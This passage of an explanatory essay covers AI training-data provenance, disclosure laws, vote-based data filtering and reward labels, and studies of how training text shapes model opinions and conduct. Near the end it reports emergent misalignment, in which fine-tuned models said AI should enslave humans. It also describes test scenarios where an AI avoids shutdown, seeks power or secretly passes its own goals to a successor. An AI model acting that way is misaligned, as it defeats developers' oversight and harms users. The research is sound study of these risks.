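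*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) extended the group's work to speech and video, examining nearly 4,000 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying content in widely used datasets came with noncommercial restrictions, as the father's photo did. Some of these restrictions may not be enforceable, but a user who reads only the dataset's licence would not know about them.

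### The European summary of training content

Voluntary documentation remains patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a review of 32,111 documentation pages on the hosting site Hugging Face found that only 44% of models had a model card, a page describing the model. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers pretraining and post-training.

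| How the developer got the data | What it must publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name and link of each large one, and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl |
| Licences from rights holders | Whether it has any, and for which media, such as text or video | Reddit posts |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Spirit Airlines' archive |
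| Its own crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | A forum's threads |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and a general description of the services | LinkedIn posts in a Microsoft model |

If Google trains a model on Spirit's archive and offers the model in Europe, it will probably have to name the archive, because the sale was widely reported. Reddit's users would learn much less, since a developer that licenses their posts only has to tick "yes" for licensed data and "text" for its type. The Commission allows such a short answer because the rights holders are parties to the licences. That makes sense for a newspaper that licenses its own articles, but Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and had no part in the deals.

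The diabetes forum could also go unnamed. Its address might appear in the list of domains if the developer's own crawler collected the threads, but if they came through Common Crawl, the developer only has to name Common Crawl.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

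Enforcement seems to have increased the number of published summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral had published none. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of the same research, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models whose summaries were apparently missing.

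### Two summaries compared

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency and usefulness, using up to 242 weighted questions. It treats optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law.

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The Initiative filled in every field, marked the ones that did not apply, and scored full marks for describing its public datasets. Someone with technical skills could look up those datasets and search them for a particular forum. The Initiative had an easier job than a large technology company because it does not run a social network or an email service.

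Microsoft's document for Phi-4, a small language model, received a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about the data it had used by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data. A LinkedIn member could not tell from the document whether Phi-4 had been trained on LinkedIn posts. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft intended the document as the official summary. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish one.

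The best-known models fall between these two. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives one reason for such grades. In August, no developer had listed the websites it had crawled, although the form requires this. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not name the version. The lab also looked for the websites used to train Claude and found no information about them, although Reddit accuses Anthropic in a lawsuit of training Claude on scraped posts.

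### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets that covers 12 topics, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether the data includes personal information.

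OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements about their training data, but mostly described it in general categories. Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI said its data included material "that may be protected by copyright" and material in the public domain, and that Anthropic used similar wording. The firm thinks the two companies wrote their statements to satisfy the law without revealing individual datasets. Most large collections of web text would fit both descriptions, so the statements do not help someone find out whether a developer used data from a particular service.

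Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's AI training-transparency law on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

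In May, xAI asked the federal appeals court for the western states to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

### Trade secrets and scale

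Developers object to disclosure mainly because their choice of data is valuable when rivals do not know it. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argues that disclosure "hands competitors a roadmap". This concern is serious for some information, such as the proportions of computer code and fiction in the training data, which a developer may spend months working out and a rival could quickly copy.

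Neither law requires developers to disclose that recipe, however. On the European form, developers report the size of their text data by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. The argument for secrecy is weakest for data from a company's own services. If Microsoft disclosed that it had trained a model on LinkedIn posts, its rivals still could not get LinkedIn's archive, but LinkedIn's members would know to look for the opt-out.

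Supporters of the California law, such as CAIDP, object that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. This objection is incomplete, because American law can protect a secret selection of material even if each item is public. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief to the appeals court, argues more convincingly that people need information about how companies build these systems to make informed choices as consumers and citizens. A company can name its main sources and still keep its exact selection secret.

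The other objection is scale, since no developer could describe billions of pages one by one. The Commission accepts this and does not require a list of individual works. A list of domains is much easier to produce, because a crawler uses the address of each page to fetch it, and a program can add up the text from each site. The Commission lets developers publish the list as a downloadable file and smaller companies name fewer domains. For older models, developers can leave out information that would be disproportionately hard to find, as long as they explain why.

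A long list is still hard for an ordinary reader to use, so a search page would help more. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. In 2019 NBC News obtained IBM's list of photos and built a page where Flickr users could enter their username to see whether IBM had used their pictures. If developers offered a similar page for websites and included the sites they got through Common Crawl, the nurse could enter the forum's address to see whether it was in their data.

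## How a social platform's selection rules shape a model

Social platforms made many of the choices about which text reaches a model long before developers collected it, so even a complete list of the model's sources would not explain why some text was included and other text was not. Moderators decided which posts stayed up, ranking software determined who saw them, and readers voted on what they saw. Developers later reused the votes, first to choose and weight web pages and then to teach models which of two answers people prefer. This reuse is also purpose drift, because people upvote a post to move it up a page, not to grade it as training data.

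### Karma and WebText

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on millions of web pages that people had found worth reading, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much. Instead, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). It treated that score as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

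The resulting corpus, WebText, covered links up to December 2017. OpenAI then added links from January to October 2018 to make WebText2, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A Reddit post starts with one point, so two upvotes could be enough to meet the low threshold of three karma.

Reddit users voted on links, but OpenAI took the text from the linked pages, which were on other people's websites. An article by a reporter who had never used Reddit could end up in WebText, while an equally good article that nobody had posted there was left out.

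OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers built a public imitation, OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* supplying the most. The paper also cites 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

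### How much GPT-3 relied on Reddit's votes

A developer can decide what share of the training text comes from each source, whatever the source's size. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published the shares for GPT-3:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
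| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl made up 60% of these, or 180 billion, drawn from a dataset of 410 billion, so the average Common Crawl token appeared in training 0.44 times. WebText2 made up 22%, or 66 billion, drawn from a dataset of only 19 billion, so its average token appeared about 3.5 times. On these figures, the average WebText2 token appeared 7.9 times as often as the average Common Crawl token.

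The table's last column gives a lower ratio, 2.9 / 0.44 = 6.6, because the published shares and passes are slightly inconsistent. By either method, a page that a few Reddit users had liked counted about seven times as much per word as an ordinary page from the crawl.

Votes also helped to choose the Common Crawl text. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl pages from WebText, Wikipedia and books, which served as examples of good text. The classifier gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, compared with about 3% for a score of 0.5 and 1 in 512 for a score of 0. Pages without votes could therefore be included, and they had a better chance if they resembled pages with votes.

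### What developers do now

GPT-3's data mixture is now out of date. The companies behind today's leading commercial models disclose little about theirs, so most of what is known about current practice comes from developers who publish their methods.

Some filters for training data still use Reddit's votes. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of choosing training data, trained a classifier on 200,000 examples of good text. Half were artificial conversations with an assistant, and half were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples contain no encyclopedia articles or books, so the classifier gives higher scores to pages that look like questions and answers.

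*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:" were among the words that raised a page's score most, which is a rather superficial way to judge quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found nonsense that the same kind of classifier had rated as certainly good, and well-written, informative pages that it had rated at zero. Even so, *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the classifier to build another corpus, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it as the baseline for judging newer classifiers.

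Other developers have replaced readers' votes with a language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu's developers used Meta's Llama 3 to rate how educational a sample of pages was, then trained a classifier to predict those ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style tests, while models trained on DataComp-LM's selection did better on common-sense tests. Its developers settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM. The Swiss model *Apertus* (2025) was also trained on FineWeb-Edu, and on a version of DataComp-LM's corpus filtered with the same classifier.

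Developers still repeat the text they like best, but they set the weights more carefully. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, introduced a method that repeats higher-scoring pages more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* applies it to twenty tiers of web text. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), researchers chose the weights for five sources, including Reddit and Stack Exchange, by testing small models on different mixtures. However, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which repeating even a small part of the training data made models worse at predicting new text.

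### Whose writing a quality filter favours

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing passes a filter like GPT-3's. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, with OpenWebText in place of WebText, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the question because the writers are of similar ages and the articles can be linked to census data by the school's postcode. The researchers then analyzed 968 of the schools using regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of related factors.

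Articles scored modestly higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban or better-educated areas. A school's average score rose by about one percentage point if local home values doubled, or if the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. A school in a wholly rural county scored about seven points below one in a wholly urban county. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

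An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. If forum posts follow the same pattern, the nurse's short question about meals, insulin and night shifts was unlikely to be selected.

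The scores also corresponded poorly to other ideas of quality. Reliable news sites scored no better than unreliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction. The filter favoured text that resembled its training examples, whether or not that text was true or well written.

The school study shows that a filter can favour some groups of writers even though nobody designed it to. It cannot show how much of this preference is due to Reddit, because the filter was also trained on Wikipedia and books. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered articles, so the study does not show what a model loses when rural teenagers' articles are removed.

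### How upvotes become reward labels

Developers can also use votes in post-training, where they affect which of many possible answers a model gives. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to give each answer a score that predicts how much people will like it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Training a reward model requires many pairs of answers labeled to show which is better, and paying people to label them is expensive. Question-and-answer sites already have millions of such pairs, with users' votes as the labels.

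In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit. They scored each Stack Exchange answer by adding one to its upvotes, taking the base-2 logarithm and rounding the result. An answer got another point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, and an accepted answer with 30 upvotes scored 6. For Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one.

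The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose the nurse had asked on Reddit. One reply explains carefully how to shift an insulin dose, and another is a joke about hospital coffee. A half-trained reward model scores the careful reply 2.0 and the joke 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's probability that the careful reply wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. But the joke got 40 upvotes and the careful reply got 12, so the label marks the joke as better. The model had given that outcome a probability of 18%, so its error is 1.7, compared with 0.2 if the careful reply had won. Training then raises the joke's score and lowers the careful reply's.

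Askell and colleagues trained models on the sites' votes first, then on smaller sets of comparisons, such as summaries that paid workers had ranked. The first stage helped larger models learn more from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and it helped more when the researchers reduced the sites' rankings to "good" and "bad" labels. With 500 comparisons, the simpler labels raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. The researchers suspected that a model trained on a site's full ranking often has to unlearn it before it can learn a different one.

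### What an upvote measures besides quality

A comment's score depends partly on timing, because early comments get more readers and collect more votes, however good they are. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a public collection of 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, reduces this problem by including a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, so a head start cannot explain its lead.

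Votes also attract more votes. Lev Muchnik and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one false upvote, and those comments finished with average ratings 25% higher than the others. Checking which comment was posted first does not remove this effect, so the dataset's creators warn that its labels may differ from what people would choose without seeing the score.

A high score does not mean that a comment is true. Most of the comments in the Stanford collection cite no sources. The history forum r/AskHistorians is an exception, because its moderators expect citations. Voters there choose among answers that have already passed a check, so an upvote means something different from one on a forum that does not remove jokes, but a reward model trained on both forums gets the same kind of label from each.

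The dataset's creators report that a model trained on all the forums can pick the winning comment 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on cooking questions does badly on questions about cars, which suggests that it largely learns one community's taste. The creators collected the comments without an agreement with Reddit, which now sells licences to such data. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor, adds votes from Stack Exchange.

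Votes can still be useful despite these weaknesses. On a programming site, people often upvote an answer because they tried the code and it worked. Votes are weakest as labels where readers cannot easily check an answer, as with advice about insulin.

### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Social networks rank posts largely by engagement (likes, replies and shares), which rewards posts that people react to quickly. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a model trained on such posts. They took public posts written on Twitter (now X) between 2021 and 2023 and defined junk posts in two ways.

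Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares and replies in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the content definition, junk meant superficial or attention-seeking posts, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by this definition, and its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

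The researchers took four finished models of 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and pretrained them further on either junk or comparison posts. In the engagement test, each set of posts had about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then repeated a short course of instruction training. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B, under the engagement definition.

| Test (scores from 0 to 100) | Before | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
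|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Junk defined by content did less damage. The science score, for example, was 67.7 after training on it and 76.6 after training on better posts. After training on junk defined by engagement, the model's most common fault was answering without reasoning first, which accounted for 84% of its failures on the science questions.

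Short posts might teach a model to write short answers, so the researchers also separated the effects of length and popularity. Popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points and length alone by 10, but length did more harm on long texts. Popular posts probably also differ from ignored ones in subject and tone, so the result does not prove that popularity itself causes the damage. Still, it suggests that a developer could use engagement figures to spot harmful text that a filter for writing quality would miss.

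Attempts to repair the model only partly worked. The researchers trained it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Training on clean web text helped less than these examples did. The best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. When GPT-4o mini pointed out the model's mistakes, the model skipped its reasoning roughly as rarely as the original did, but it could not correct itself without help.

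The experiment gives good evidence that this training harmed these models, because the junk and comparison groups were trained the same way on the same amount of text. It is much weaker evidence that social posts do harm in ordinary pretraining, because the researchers trained finished models only on tweets, whereas developers mix social posts with a great deal of other text. When only 20% of the posts were junk, Llama's science score was 71.2, less than a point below the comparison group. The ignored posts used for the comparison group also account for about half of the rise in the psychopathy score, so training on any tweets may have disturbed the model's earlier training.

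### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case where a platform's worst text was useful. They trained small models from scratch on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised 4chan's share of the corpus in steps from 0% to 25%.

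They expected this to help because of how a model stores ideas. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in them that corresponds to an idea such as toxicity. A developer can then push the numbers away from that direction as the model writes, a technique called steering. But a model stores more ideas than it has separate directions, so some directions overlap, and pushing on one also moves others. Li and colleagues measured an idea's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other, which is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. In a toy model, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of it.

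The 4chan posts seemed to have the same effect on toxicity. The next table compares a model trained only on C4 with one that got 10% of its training text from 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the prediction error is the average error per token on ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Error, C4 only | Toxicity, with 4chan | Error, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
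| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan was more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering and lost much less of its ability to predict text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised the error from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half on average. Increasing the share of 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

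Li and colleagues showed that the benefit extended beyond steering to training on preferred answers. But their models had only about a billion weights, and they tested one kind of bad text from one forum. The benefit also depends on the treatment staying in place. Anyone who downloads the model and switches off the steering gets the more toxic version, so the method better suits a company that runs its own model than one that gives its weights away.

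The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Xing and colleagues retrained finished models and measured mainly reasoning and safety, while Li and colleagues mixed bad text into pretraining and measured mainly toxicity after treatment. Both groups found that a small share of bad text did little harm to a model's abilities. Neither group tested the case that matters most to developers, a large model trained on a normal mixture including ordinary social media posts.

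### Whether to filter at all

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already reported that models trained on a filtered version of the Pile produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. Removing the most toxic 9% of the corpus cut the researchers' measure of toxic output by 18%, but their measure of recognition by only 1%.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further than Li and colleagues and argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models repeatedly on a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. These larger models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

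One of the five versions used DataComp-LM's full pipeline, including the classifier trained on popular Reddit answers. It kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a model would soon have seen all of it. Mohri and colleagues found the same pattern with a looser filter and samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They estimate that for a 240-trillion-token crawl, training without the filter could give better results at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about three million times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Below that amount, developers have good reason to keep filtering. The study measured how well models predicted text, not whether they behaved well.

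Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give a reason to filter training data even when computing power is plentiful, because their method worked better as models grew. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to the models' other abilities. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. They could still train the filtered models to respond to medical questions as intended. This is evidence against reading Li and colleagues' result broadly, to mean that a model must learn a lot about any subject before developers can control how it uses that knowledge. Toxicity may still be an exception, because it is a way of speaking that can occur on any subject.

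Developers can also rewrite toxic text instead of keeping or deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) used a language model to find toxic passages in a corpus and reword them, with the aim of preserving their meaning. After training on the reworded text, the largest version of GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.18, down from 0.42. Rewriting keeps the information in an angry post, but the model learns from sentences the post's author never wrote.

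Platforms' choices would still shape a model trained without quality filters. Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to, so popularity affects the crawl before anyone filters it. Developers also cannot train on comments that moderators deleted before the crawler came, or that users never wrote because their earlier posts got no replies.

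## Opinions and conduct learned from text written for other purposes

A model can learn things from a document that the writer never meant to teach. A model trained on the diabetes forum may pick up facts and opinions, such as when to take insulin or what members think of health insurers, and patterns of conduct, such as answering a frightened stranger patiently. Suppose the forum also has an off-topic board, where members argued in 2009 about the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model may pick up ideas there about how an AI behaves, which matter because the developer will later train the model to act as one.

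### Whose opinions a model gives

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The models answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation.

The researchers treated the probabilities a model gave to the answers "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its spread of opinion. They compared it with people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one spread into the other. For a question with *N* answers, the score is

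alignment = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

Suppose everyone in a survey chooses "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends with "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on the next step, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0.

On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Post-training shifted which groups they resembled. Ada, an early OpenAI model without post-training, scored 0.81 for agreement with very conservative Americans and 0.80 for agreement with liberals. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 and 0.72, so it was closer to liberals but matched both groups less well than Ada did. It often put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden, which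 lowers the score for any group whose members disagree with each other.

None of the nine models, all now obsolete, represented people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that the narrow range of answers is a particular problem in models trained to follow instructions.

Surveying a model shows which opinions it gives but not where they came from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with their training documents. They studied three model families with separate training data, including Olmo 3 and Pythia, and used other language models to sort large samples of the documents by political leaning. On average, about 5% of pretraining documents leaned left or right. There were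 between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

The researchers then scored each body of text on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The score is (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents supporting a policy and *O* is the number opposing it. For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a score of 0.5. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version.

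The models' scores closely followed those of their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88. In Olmo 3, the correlation was at least 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the first post-training stage. This suggests that post-training strengthened opinions that were already there.

But the result does not show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. The positions expressed in the pretraining corpora were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores, that a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation does not show what would happen if a developer changed the text.

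*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which models were further trained on particular online news, television or radio content. The adapted models' answers helped to predict how people who followed the same media had answered surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. Journalists had produced this content to inform an audience, but training on it also gave the models some of that audience's opinions.

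### Models trained only on old text

Developers can use libraries' scans for a different test, by training a model only on text from before a chosen year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

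Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computing power. The twin did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The researchers suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

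There is less evidence about the attitudes of such models. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and may offend users, but they do not measure how often. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on two models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and invented contradictory figures. When given a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

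One prompt on a loaded topic cannot show how often prejudice appears, but the contrast suggests that this depends heavily on what the user asks. A modern model trained partly on Harvard's scans is also trained on a lot of later text that rejects prejudiced views. It would probably express them less readily than a model trained only on old text, though a prompt in the style of an old newspaper might still bring them out.

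Keeping later influences out of a period model is difficult. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War because modern text got past its filter. Its developers based part of its post-training on old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but they also used Claude to grade its answers, and a smaller version wrote in "listicles". In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in their own model by using only words from historical documents in the answers for its instruction training.

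Even a model trained on old texts with no later material mixed in would represent only what people wrote down and libraries kept. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that such a model may not represent how the writers thought, and that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. A student who asks the model what Victorians thought about poverty may mostly learn what Victorian publishers chose to print.

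### How narrow training can change conduct

The chatbot Iruda took its replies from sentences users had written, so it repeated their prejudices. A model that writes its own text can learn a habit from one kind of material and show it in an unrelated setting.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, studied an extreme case that they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Then they asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers to a selected set of these questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.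 The researchers call this emergent misalignment. (An AI is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users intend.)

Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, such as for a security lesson. The researchers hypothesise that the model responds to the intent the answers appear to show, as well as to the code. A possible mechanism is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens a feature in one setting strengthens it in others.

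This is good evidence that conduct can spread from one subject to another, but it does not show that reused archives make models malicious. Researchers generated the coding examples for the experiment, and every answer was insecure. Public code also contains many security flaws, which GPT-4o had presumably seen in pretraining, yet it gave no harmful answers before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues cite another team's finding that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. Bad insulin advice from a few members of the diabetes forum would be a tiny part of any corpus.

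Betley and colleagues note that most experiments of this kind use at least partly artificial data. One exception used incorrect answers written by people. Its models also became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence, so it may have been a different problem.

Pretraining may still affect how far bad conduct spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state before narrow training partly predicted its answers afterwards. They did not trace that state to particular documents.

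### What models learn about AI from stories and forum posts

Text about AI is an especially clear case of purpose drift, because a model's use of the text can be the opposite of what its author intended. A novelist frightens readers with a computer that kills its crew, and a safety researcher helps developers prevent deception by describing how an AI might deceive them. Forum members who argued about *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 2009 were passing the time. None of these people was writing instructions for an AI, but a model that has to continue a conversation as "an AI assistant" may draw on what they wrote about how AIs act.

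In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The standard model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For a second model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of what remained. The blocklist would probably have removed the thread about *2001*, since it covered characters such as that story's computer, HAL 9000.

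Other models were trained on the full text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction in which an AI faced a serious choice and behaved either well or badly. The documents were included throughout training for some models and only at the end for others, in an extra billion tokens, half of them artificial.

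The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but would help an AI, for example by letting it gain power or avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers reserved the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread to new situations. All the models then went through the same post-training.

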